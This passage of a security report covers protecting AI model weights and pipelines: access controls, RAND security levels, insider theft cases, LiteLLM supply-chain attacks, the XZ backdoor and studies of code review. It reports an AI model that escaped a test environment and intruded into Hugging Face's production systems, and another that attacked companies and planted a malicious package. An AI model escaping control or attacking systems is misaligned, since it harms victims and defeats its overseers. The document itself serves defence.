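They distinguish recommendations, which an organisation should follow, from considerations, which it should think about following.

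| Measure | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give people and programs only the access they need | PS.1.1, PS.1.3 | Recommendation |
| Allow only indirect access to weights | PS.1.1 | Recommendation |
| Prevent all human access to weights | PS.1.1 | Consideration |
| Store reward models separately from AI models and data | PS.1.1 | Recommendation |
| Monitor the confidentiality of non-public data and the integrity of all data | PS.1.2 | Recommendation |
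| Keep weights and configuration parameters separate from training data | PS.1.3 | Recommendation |
| Add protections in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by several people or an air gap | PS.1.3 | Recommendation |

With indirect access, the shop's team members could send prompts to the model through a service but couldn't open its weights file. A reward model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. If it is stored separately from the model, a thief who steals one key doesn't get both the model and the tool for improving it. An air-gapped system has no network connection to the outside.

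Under PS.1.1, secure code storage should include model weights, although they can be kept separately from the code. This fills a gap in the guidance on AIS-12, which doesn't mention weights.

The risk of theft depends heavily on how many people have access. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance each year of taking over any given employee's account. If 100 accounts can each download the weights, the attacker has about a 39% chance of taking over at least one in a year (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). With 10 accounts, the chance is about 5%. If every download also needs approval from a second of those 10 people, the attacker needs two accounts, and the chance falls to about 0.1%. These figures assume that the takeovers are independent and that the approval system has no flaws. They also exclude insider theft, since two of those employees could defeat the approval requirement by conspiring.

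Encryption protects the weights if somebody steals a disk, but many storage services decrypt a file automatically for anyone who presents a valid key. Anyone who used the key in the shop's configuration file would have got readable weights. Hashes and digital signatures, which PS.1.3 also lists, can reveal that someone has altered a file but not that someone has copied it.

The supplement does not cover the deployment and operation of AI systems. This seriously limits its protection against theft, because a model must be loaded into a server's memory to answer customers. A team could follow all three tasks and then have its release job copy the weights to a poorly protected server. OWASP recommends confidential computing where available. It uses special hardware features to hide a model's parameters from its own engineers, even while the model runs.

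### RAND's security levels

NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much protection its weights need. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) offers a scale for that decision. It identifies 38 ways of attacking weights and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
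| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | The leading state cyber agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The same agencies when the target is a top priority |

Because the levels are defined by which attackers a laboratory can stop, it might adopt dozens of measures and still be at SL2 if one engineer could carry the weights out on a disk. This definition also makes the levels hard to verify, since nobody can test a system against a foreign intelligence agency's best effort. Nevo and colleagues thought that SL5 was out of reach in 2024 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

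The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework use RAND's scale and recommend protection between SL2 and SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Anthropic has its own scale. When it activated its ASL-3 standard in May 2025, it reported more than 100 security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights and early limits on how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. But it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard was meant to stop. RAND's SL3 includes insiders, so the similar names are misleading. Both companies were describing their own plans and measures, which is weaker evidence than an outside test.

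### Insider cases and an accidental release

In the best-known criminal case over stolen AI technology, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. As far as the public record shows, the case did not involve model weights. Ding downloaded the pages to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. By then he had founded an AI company in China.

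In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government. The trade secret convictions stand. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reported on 19 October that he was appealing.

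According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026), Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents. Even if that is true, the files spent months outside Google's control. Branch protection and code review could not have stopped him, because they control changes to files and he only needed to copy them. Narrower read permissions might have helped, as might an alert when an employee repeatedly sends confidential files to a personal account.

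In the OpenAI case, which is still open, staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Federal authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer, on 9 October. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, adds that the room regularly hosted discussions of unpublished research and product plans and the recorder's contents were encrypted.

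Alfozan faces one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors have not charged him with taking model weights or any other files. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) reported that a judge agreed on 24 November to release him on a $1 million bond. His lawyer argues that prosecutors have found no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, while prosecutors caution against assuming that their investigation is complete. The trial is set for 20 January, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). If the allegation is true, the device could have captured training methods that researchers discussed aloud, which file controls cannot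 protect.

Anthropic itself accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its programming agent. On 31 March 2026 the company published a new version on npm, a public server for software packages, and included a source map, a file that developers use to trace compressed code back to the original when debugging. It let anyone recover about 512,000 lines of code in some 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging and reported that the release had exposed no customer data or credentials. The package did not contain Claude's weights either, because Claude Code runs on the user's computer and sends requests to models on Anthropic's servers.

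People quickly copied the code to GitHub. Anthropic sent copyright notices to have the copies removed, but it couldn't revoke the code the way it could have revoked a leaked key. The mistake was in what the company packaged for release, so a more careful review of the source would not have prevented it. A release job can guard against this by comparing the finished package with a list of approved files and stopping if the package contains any others.

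### Limits on outgoing traffic

A large model's size makes its weights easier to protect than documents or code. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. The time needed to copy it is

time = size in bits ÷ bits per second

At 1 gigabit per second, copying the file would take about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 1 megabit per second, it would take about 185 days, and a security team that checked its traffic once a week would have its first chance to notice before the thief had copied 4% of the file.

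This protection applies however the thief got in. A dishonest engineer, someone with a stolen key and an attacker who has exploited an unknown software flaw all have to move the same 2 terabytes. Branch protection affects them only if they try to change the repository.

The same limits protect smaller things far less well. The last row assumes 5,000 bytes of plain text per page.

| What the thief copies | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
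|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion weights | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |
| The shop's model | 14 gigabytes | 2 minutes | 31 hours |
| 2,000 pages of text | 10 megabytes | Less than a second | 80 seconds |

The shop could delay a thief by a day or so, which helps only if somebody is watching. A speed limit is practically useless for protecting documents like those Ding took. It also protects a large model less than the first row suggests, because a copy that stores each weight in half a byte would be a quarter of the size and take about 46 days to transfer.

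A busy provider also can't limit all its traffic to 1 megabit per second. If its models send 10,000 answers a second, at 3,000 bytes each, the legitimate traffic is 240 megabits per second, enough to carry 2 terabytes in less than 19 hours. The provider therefore has to separate answers from other traffic. The machines that hold the weights can pass answers to a second group of machines, which send them to customers, and a strict limit can apply to all other traffic leaving the first group. These measures don't stop someone who can remove a disk from the building, so the provider also needs physical security.

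Repository controls can help protect the limit on network speed. Many teams keep their network settings in a repository, where one unreviewed commit could raise the limit from 1 megabit to 1 gigabit per second and cut the copying time from 185 days to an afternoon. A reviewer can easily recognise that change, and requiring two approvals would stop one person from making it alone, provided nobody can change the limit directly on the network equipment.

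## Compromised dependencies and release pipelines

The shop can limit who reads its files and how fast data leaves its network, but the software it installs runs with access the shop has already granted. A library that the training job loads can use every key the job has, including the one that gives access to customers' conversations.

The threat of an insecure supply chain covers three situations that call for different responses.

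A *vulnerable* dependency contains an unintentional flaw that an attacker can exploit. LiteLLM, a popular open-source program for connecting software to AI models, had such a flaw in early 2026. Dholakia and Jaffer reported in *Security Update* that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 allowed SQL injection, in which an outsider inserts database commands into an ordinary request. Upgrading to version 1.83.7 fixed the problem.

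A *malicious* dependency is harmful by design, so upgrading doesn't help and the team has to keep it out. G DATA (2026), a security company, describes a case in which an Anthropic model independently attacked several companies and placed a malicious package on PyPI, the public server for Python packages. The package was available for less than an hour but infected 15 systems.

An attacker can also take over the release pipeline of a trusted dependency and publish a harmful version under its name. Earlier versions are still safe, so users should roll back to one. The advice for a vulnerable dependency is nearly the opposite, because its newest version is usually the safest. A team often has to decide whether to upgrade before it knows which problem it faces.

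### Why AI projects are exposed

LiteLLM lets a program call more than 100 language model services in a single format. Companies also run it as a gateway for all their requests. The gateway keeps the keys for providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon in one database, so a break-in at one server exposes them all, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum.

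*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* reports that LiteLLM is downloaded over 95 million times a month. Many users never chose it, because other packages install it automatically. Trend Micro found that software ranging from basic scripts to advanced coding agents depends on it. Each indirect dependency adds risk. If the shop's project relied on 150 packages and each had a 0.1% chance of being taken over in a given year, the chance of at least one takeover would be about 14% (1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰).

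AI projects also have expensive computing power to steal. An attacker can use a stolen cloud account to run AI models at the account owner's expense, or use a training machine's processors for something else. Training jobs often start on newly rented machines and reinstall every dependency, and each reinstall is another chance to download a compromised release.

Attackers can exploit a poorly secured LiteLLM gateway without a malicious release. In *Off Guard*, a study with Amitai Cohen for Wiz, Shriki (2026) scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM installations reachable from the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication.

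### The October 2026 attack on LiteLLM

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by Wang (2026) with LiteLLM's director of security, Oliver Jensen, traces the attack to a configuration file that someone committed to a public repository on 27 May 2026. The file contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, a tool for running AI agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and realized the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but never revoked the master key.

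The key still worked 136 days later. Push blocking might have stopped the original commit if the scanner had recognised the key's format. Revoking the key at any time before 10 October would have closed this route. LiteLLM could have caught the oversight by checking that the old key no longer worked before closing the incident.

On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the Agent Platform. The platform's agents proposed code changes on GitHub, and LiteLLM had given them a token belonging to the owner of its GitHub organisation. The attacker copied the token and gained control of every repository. GitHub normally asks owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but it doesn't apply that check to this type of token. A separate account with permission only to open pull requests would have contained the damage, because its token could not have switched off branch protection.

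The attacker next went after other people's tokens. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), new jobs appeared on temporary branches of two repositories at 22:11 UTC that evening. The jobs sent out secrets from LiteLLM's build system, including the GitHub tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights. Branch protection didn't prevent this, because the jobs could run without a merge into the main branch. LiteLLM could have reserved its secrets for jobs on protected branches, although someone with the owner's token might have changed that setting. Keeping engineers' personal tokens out of the build system would have been safer.

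LiteLLM then had more than ten days to discover the theft. *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran* (Zanki, 2026) described the jobs publicly only after the malicious release. An alert whenever a new job read a secret might have revealed the jobs in time.

On the morning of 21 October, the attacker tried to change the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases. The change would make the release job fetch its source code from a lookalike repository, "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of "BerriAI/litellm". Branch protection at first blocked the merge because the attacker could not get the required approval. The attacker then used the owner's token to override the protection and pushed the change directly.

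This was a failure of enforcement, like the exemption for administrators in the shop's repository. Requiring more approvals would not have solved it, because an owner can switch off that rule too. LiteLLM needed a check that the owner's GitHub account couldn't change, such as a package server that publishes each release only after a maintainer confirms it with a separate hardware key.

The company normally had something similar. An authorised engineer started each release, and a special account locked to a physical device in the office approved it. Earlier that week, the team had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often. Any two engineers could now start and approve a release, so the attacker, who had tokens from two engineers, could do both alone. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device requirement, so keeping it would have made the attack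 harder but might not have stopped it.

LiteLLM's own pipeline then ["built, signed and published"] version 1.107.0. The signature was genuine, but it showed only that LiteLLM's pipeline had made the package. The package did not correspond to the source code in the official repository, because the pipeline had built it from the lookalike repository. Someone who read the official source code would probably have found nothing wrong.

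### Two hours online

The malicious package appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC. A researcher at the security company Upwind reported the attack at 12:06, but LiteLLM's team learned of the release only shortly before 13:00 (6 a.m. in California). PyPI blocked the package at 13:23, an hour and 44 minutes after publication. The pipeline had also published Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. These stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them.

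*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 downloads of the bad version. At 95 million downloads a month, LiteLLM would receive about 230,000 in an hour and 44 minutes. If that rate still held in October, about a fifth of the downloads were of the bad version, perhaps because many users had pinned an older version in their dependency lists. The number of victims is uncertain because one team's automated jobs can download a package many times.

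The malware stole credentials and ran whenever Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

### The March attack and its delayed effects

Attackers had already published malicious versions of LiteLLM on 24 March, by a different route.

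| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Compromised security scanner | Master key exposed in May |
| Stolen access used for the release | PyPI publishing token | GitHub tokens of the owner and two engineers |
| Method of publication | Direct upload to PyPI | LiteLLM's release pipeline |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Official Docker images | Unaffected | Malicious |

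The scanner was Trivy, which LiteLLM ran in its build jobs to look for known flaws. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how attackers who had compromised Trivy used it to obtain a publishing token and released malicious versions of LiteLLM and another package, telnyx. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that its official Docker image was not affected because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

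A bug in the malware helped expose this attack by making it start more and more copies of itself until the computer crashed. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, the attack was discovered after a plugin for the code editor Cursor installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. Malware without such a bug might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

LiteLLM then moved its releases to a separate repository and stopped relying on a permanent PyPI token. These changes addressed the March attack, but the October attacker controlled the new pipeline and did not need to steal a publishing token.

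In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases in March might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations and hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. G DATA attributes the new information to a report by the security company CloudSEK and warns that thieves may wait before using stolen credentials. Months without suspicious activity are therefore a poor reason to leave old keys in place.

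An attacker can exploit a package's name without breaking into its pipeline, as happened to PyTorch in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly builds, experimental versions published every day, depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI, and Python's installer, pip, installed that one instead. People who installed the Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December could have received it. The malware collected system information and files, including keys used to log in to other machines. PyTorch's stable releases were unaffected. The developers closed this gap by renaming the dependency and reserving its new name on PyPI. A list of approved hashes would also have led pip to reject the malicious package.

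### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Teams that download models also depend on the hosting site's security. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that an autonomous AI agent system carried out an entire intrusion into part of the company's production systems in July. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) later identified the agent system as an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment.

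The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the company also verified that its container images and published packages were clean. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

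The attack began with a malicious dataset in Hugging Face's data-processing pipeline. A hosting site has to process files from strangers, so it should use machines that hold no valuable credentials and can't reach the rest of its systems. The shop's training job should be isolated in the same way, on a smaller scale, because it opens a base model that outsiders made.

The shop could have detected a replaced base model by checking it against the hash it had recorded. A team downloading the model for the first time would have had no hash to check against, unless the publisher had listed one somewhere the intruder couldn't alter.

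### Exact versions and hashes

Suppose the shop's team uses LiteLLM to send conversations to an outside model for labelling. If the team's dependency list contains only the name "litellm", each new machine installs the latest release. The team can pin the version by writing "litellm==1.106.2" instead, and the installer will then fetch that version even after a newer one appears.

The team also has to pin the packages that LiteLLM installs. A locking tool can find every direct and indirect dependency and record its exact version and hashes in a file. The installer rejects any package that is missing from this file or has a different hash. The team commits the file, so later changes to it appear in a pull request.

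The hashes matter because a version number doesn't always identify one fixed file. A Python release can contain several files for different kinds of computer, and its maintainers can add more. The developer Simon Willison quotes an announcement from July 2026 that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. Before that change, an attacker with publishing rights could have added a malicious file to an old, trusted release. PyPI knew of no case of this happening.

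Tags are an unreliable way to identify software because they can be redirected to different code. Future AGI's *LiteLLM Compromised* reports that LiteLLM ran the Trivy scanner without a pinned version before the March attack. But even a version tag might not have helped, because the attackers had redirected all seven tags of setup-trivy, a tool for installing Trivy, to malicious code. Only pinning setup-trivy to a commit ID would have kept its code from changing. In October, the Docker tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to a malicious LiteLLM image for a time, so users who had chosen the "stable" version were no safer than those who had chosen the latest. They could have pinned the image's hash instead.

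*Your AI Gateway Got Owned* (2026) stresses that pinning a version doesn't show that it is safe. If someone on the shop's team had updated the file at noon UTC on 21 October, the locking tool would have recorded the malicious package's hash, and the installer would have accepted the package as correct. The pull request would have shown a new version number and some new hashes, so a reviewer would have had little reason to object.

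### Waiting before adopting a new release

A team can reduce this danger by refusing new releases until they have been public for some time. Cloudsmith, which sells package hosting, recommends waiting 7 to 14 days. Even a 7-day wait would have protected a team from both LiteLLM attacks, because PyPI blocked the malicious versions within two hours.

A delay works only if somebody else finds the problem in the meantime. In March, discovery depended on a user whose computer crashed, so if every user had waited a week, the malware might have stayed undiscovered for that week. But in October, a security researcher reported the release after 27 minutes. If specialists continue to examine new packages as they appear, most teams can wait without making everyone else much less safe. Waiting gives little protection against malware that stays hidden for months.

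The delay also has to cover automatic updates. Many teams use a program that opens a pull request whenever a dependency has a new version. If the program does this within minutes and a reviewer approves the change out of habit, the team will adopt a malicious release almost as quickly as if it had never pinned its dependencies.

### Short-lived credentials and isolated jobs

The maintainers of a package can make its release pipeline harder to abuse by using PyPI's trusted publishing, in which they register the repository and job that may publish the package. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed statement of its identity. PyPI checks the statement and returns a token that expires after 15 minutes. The maintainers no longer have to store a permanent token like the one attackers stole from LiteLLM in March.

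This doesn't help if an attacker controls the registered job. In October, that job submitted a malicious package to PyPI, which could not detect that someone had redirected the job to another repository. Shorter expiry times wouldn't have helped, because the pipeline took only about a minute to publish.

Isolation limits what each job can reach. If LiteLLM had run Trivy in a job without access to the publishing token, the compromised scanner could not have stolen the token, although it could still have copied any other secrets in that job. The shop could similarly run its tests on invented conversations, in a job without the key to the real ones, so that a malicious testing library would find no customer data to steal.

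Isolation is weaker when one account can change the rules for every job, as LiteLLM's owner account could. It is also weaker when jobs share a machine or a cache of downloaded files, since malware in one job may leave something behind for the next.

A project can also avoid some risks by having fewer dependencies. In May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including Mistral AI's official Python package. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly and never installed the package.

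### Component inventories

After the October attack, Neely (2026) asked in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* whether companies could list which systems used a compromised component and which keys they would need to change. A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, is meant to answer the first question by listing each program's direct and indirect dependencies with their versions. For an AI system, it should also include models and datasets.

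An inventory can't prevent an attack, but it can shorten the response. With an inventory of every machine, the shop could search for version 1.107.0 in seconds instead of reconstructing what happened from old logs. In March, LiteLLM shared scripts that searched build job records for the two malicious versions, which helped users whose records still existed.

The shop would also need to know which secrets each affected machine could access, which most inventories don't include. The Korean forum post advises victims to delete the malicious files before reinstalling LiteLLM, then replace every secret the machine could access. If the training job ran on an affected machine, those secrets would include the key to customers' conversations, even though LiteLLM never used it.

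Inventories based only on the shop's repository would miss some systems. The plugin that revealed the March attack was running in a developer's code editor, so it might not have appeared in any project's dependency list.

### Who was protected during the two hours

The table considers someone who ran an installation command for LiteLLM between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC on 21 October.

| Control | Would it have kept out version 1.107.0? |
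|---|---|
| Exact version and hash, recorded before the attack | Yes |
| Exact version and hash, recorded during the attack | No, because the recorded file was malicious |
| Seven-day delay on new releases | Yes |
| Search for known flaws | No, because no register yet listed the release |
| Short-lived publishing credentials at LiteLLM | No, because the real pipeline published it |
| Isolated build jobs at LiteLLM | No, because the attacker controlled the release job |
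| Component inventory | No, but it would have helped with the clean-up |

Pinning an exact version without a hash would also have protected users in this attack, because the attacker published a new version and didn't change the old ones. LiteLLM reported that enterprise customers on its private release were safe, which suggests that a separate publishing route can help if the attacker doesn't gain access to it.

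The malicious releases were on PyPI for about 144 minutes in total during the first ten months of 2026, so someone who installed the newest version by hand once, at a random time in that period, had about a 0.03% chance of getting one. An automated job that installed the newest version every hour was certain to get October's malicious release at least once, and had about a two in three chance of getting one in March.

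### Whether pinning delays security fixes

Pinning a dependency can also leave a team exposed to a known flaw, as it could have with LiteLLM. After the March attack, the company advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier until it announced a verified later release. Version 1.82.6 was free of the malware, but it contained the SQL injection flaw that LiteLLM disclosed in April. Security Affairs reported that attackers exploited this flaw 36 hours after its disclosure. A team that followed the March advice and never updated its pin would have avoided the malware but remained vulnerable to the SQL injection attack.

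A strict waiting period has the same drawback. If a flaw were disclosed when its fix was released, a team that waited seven days to install the fix would remain exposed for five and a half days after attackers began exploiting the flaw.

A team that pins its dependencies can still replace flawed versions quickly. It can check a public register of flaws every day and, when a pinned package appears there, change the pin to a version that contains the fix, skipping the waiting period. It should make this exception only for the versions named in the advisory, which for the SQL injection flaw were 1.83.7 and later, and should choose the earliest of them rather than the newest.

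On 15 October, *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* (Woollacott, 2026) reported advice to install a patch immediately. A user who acted on it six days later by installing the newest release could have received the malicious version. Choosing the release that fixed the flaws and recording its hash would have protected the user from both the flaws and the malicious version.

An attacker could exploit the exception by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. The team should therefore confirm the advisory with a source the package's maintainers don't control, such as a public vulnerability register. This check isn't conclusive, because registers often rely on information from maintainers, but it means the attacker has to deceive another organisation as well.

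The urgency of a fix also depends on who can reach the flawed program. If the gateway accepts requests from the whole internet, even two days may be too long to wait. If only the five team members can reach it, through a private network, the shop can usually take a few days to test the new version.

LiteLLM now sends its most serious fixes to a private registry before publishing them. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents can use a public patch to design an attack before users have upgraded. The private release gives registry users time to test the upgrade before attackers can study it. Other users keep running the flawed version without knowing about the problem, and neither pinning nor upgrading promptly can help them until the public release.

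## Whether code review and static analysis catch harmful changes

Many of the controls in the earlier sections depend on a colleague reading each change and objecting if something is wrong. At the online shop, that colleague reviews new data files, changes to the loss function, higher network limits and updated dependencies. If reviewers rarely notice harmful changes, all of these controls are weaker than they look.

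The argument that review keeps harmful changes out needs four premises:

- every change reaches a reviewer;
- the reviewer is independent of the author;
- the reviewer can recognise harm;
- nobody can forge or bypass the approval.

Each of them has failed in a well-known project.

### Changes that skip review

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has a long-established review process. As *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) describes, developers submit every change as a patch and discuss it on mailing lists, and the maintainers of the relevant part of the kernel accept or reject it. Fixes for some serious flaws have been an exception, because public discussion would reveal a flaw to attackers before users had the fix.

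*The Sound of Silence* (2020) looked for kernel changes that had not gone through the public process. It found fixes for 12 vulnerabilities in seven months of kernel development. Keeping those fixes secret was reasonable, but the study also found that some maintainers deliberately bypassed the regular process, and it concluded that someone could bring malicious code into the kernel the same way. A maintainer may still have checked such a change in private, but outsiders can't tell, and the many other developers who read the mailing lists had no chance to object.

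### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on it directly or indirectly. One person had maintained XZ Utils since 2009.

*Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) reconstructs how an attacker took over much of that work. A newcomer proposed a first patch in October 2021 and soon began to review other people's code, and did it reasonably well. In May and June 2022, two new users on the mailing list pressed the maintainer to do more. The newcomer set up the project's GitHub organisation that December and started making its releases. Most of the newcomer's contributions were documentation and translations, which attract little scrutiny. The first malicious commit came in January 2024, more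 than two years after the first patch.

The backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key into many Linux servers without a password. A reviewer could have examined little of it, as the table shows.

| Part of the backdoor | Location | What a reviewer could see |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the harmful code | Repository, in files labelled as test data | Unreadable binary files, which are normal in a compression project |
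| The step that put the code into the finished program | Release packages only | Nothing |
| Side effects | The running program | Slow logins and memory errors |

Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that one portion of the backdoor was "solely in the distributed tarballs", the packages that Linux distributions download. The source archives that GitHub generates automatically didn't contain it. Release packages often differ from the repository for legitimate reasons, so a difference alone would not have alarmed anyone.

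Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, was not reviewing XZ Utils when he noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time. He measured about 0.8 seconds for a failed login with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that checks how a program uses memory while it runs. He alerted the distributions on 28 March 2024, about a month after the first backdoored release and a month before a major Red Hat release that the attacker apparently targeted. The backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used it.

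Independence failed in this case because the attacker had become a maintainer. The original maintainer was still active and opposed the attacker's changes to how the project handled translations, but did not notice the backdoor. Correspondence, one of this report's four conditions, failed too. If an automated job had built the release packages from the repository, the attacker would have had to commit the missing step there, where other developers could have seen it, though they might still have overlooked it.

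The commit history was more useful afterwards, when the maintainer reviewed almost three years of the attacker's work and confirmed eight malicious commits. Without that record, the project would have had to distrust everything the attacker had touched.

### The University of Minnesota experiment

In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu of the University of Minnesota argued that someone could hide a serious flaw in a small patch that appeared to fix a minor problem. To support this argument, they tested the Linux kernel's reviewers without their consent by sending patches to maintainers under false names. Cook (2021), in *Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*, lists five emails, dated 4 to 21 August 2020.

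destinyland, in *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*, quotes an account of the five by the Linux news site LWN. One was an ordinary fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account. In another, the planned bug didn't work, so the patch was valid. The other three contained real bugs. Maintainers accepted none of these three, but not always because they had spotted the bug.

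The wider row over the experiment began in April 2021, when Aditya Pakki, another developer at the university, submitted a faulty patch, as Edge (2021) recounts in *Intentionally buggy commits for fame—and papers*. One kernel developer questioned the patch the next day and another rejected it the day after. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, took it for a continuation of the experiment and prepared to undo 190 of the university's earlier changes. But the patch was an honest mistake based on the output of a new static analysis tool.

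TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board's conclusion that kernel developers had "caught, or ignored" every invalid patch and that the review process had worked. That conclusion is too generous, because a maintainer who ignores a patch, or rejects it for an unrelated reason, keeps the bug out without recognising it. An attacker could correct the unrelated problem and try again.

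The researchers' conclusion is no better supported. They wrote in the University of Minnesota's *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that the buggy patches never left the email exchanges, and in their paper that they had designed the experiment to prevent a merge. The lack of a merge therefore can't show that reviewers would have stopped one. Three patches are also too few to estimate an acceptance rate. If maintainers normally accepted half of such patches, they would reject all three one time in eight (0.5³). The researchers withdrew the paper after the controversy.

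The clean-up produced better evidence, because developers re-examined the changes from the university's researchers that the kernel had already accepted. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* reports that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing and 47 fell into other categories. Reviewers had therefore let through faults in at least 9% of these patches, and as Cook points out, these faults were unintentional. The rate may not be typical of the kernel, since it comes from one group of contributors. The re-examination was also labour-intensive, with 85 developers taking part, by a reader's count under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021).

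Wu and Lu also examined past kernel vulnerabilities and found 138 that came from patches of fewer than 30 lines, all of which had passed review. They estimated that maintainers catch about 19% of the memory errors in one difficult class.

These patches were hard to judge because, as a commenter on Edge's article pointed out, checking whether such a patch fixes a real problem means repeating the author's analysis, which takes a great deal of time. AI projects have the same problem. To check an author's claim that a new term in the shop's loss function is an improvement, the reviewer would have to train the model with and without it.

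### How often people and AI reviewers notice harm

Recent studies of how well people catch security problems are small. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) followed 14 coding sessions in which developers worked with an AI assistant. Only two of the developers caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed that the AI's code let any user edit anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether there were more security concerns, and it named one. With 14 people, the true rate could be between about 2% and 43%. These developers were also writing software, so a reviewer whose only job was to look for harm might do better. For comparison, the rate for backdoored components in Langford and colleagues' study was 37%.

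*GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) tested GitHub's AI reviewer on code with known vulnerabilities. The reviewer commented mostly on style and typing errors and frequently missed serious flaws, including insecure deserialisation, the weakness that lets a pickle file run commands.

In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built a harder test from 208 attacks on ten real projects, nearly all written in Python. Each attack needed at least two separate changes to work, and most needed two or three. The researchers confirmed that all 208 attacks worked and that the projects' own tests still passed. They then tried six combinations of review tool and language model, with OpenCodeReview, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as the tools.

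The systems detected 50% to 60% of the attacks when they examined one pull request at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they examined a long run of pull requests together. Splitting an attack over several pull requests changed the detection rate by at most five percentage points. A team that uses an AI reviewer should therefore have it examine every pull request separately, even if the team also has it examine several together occasionally.

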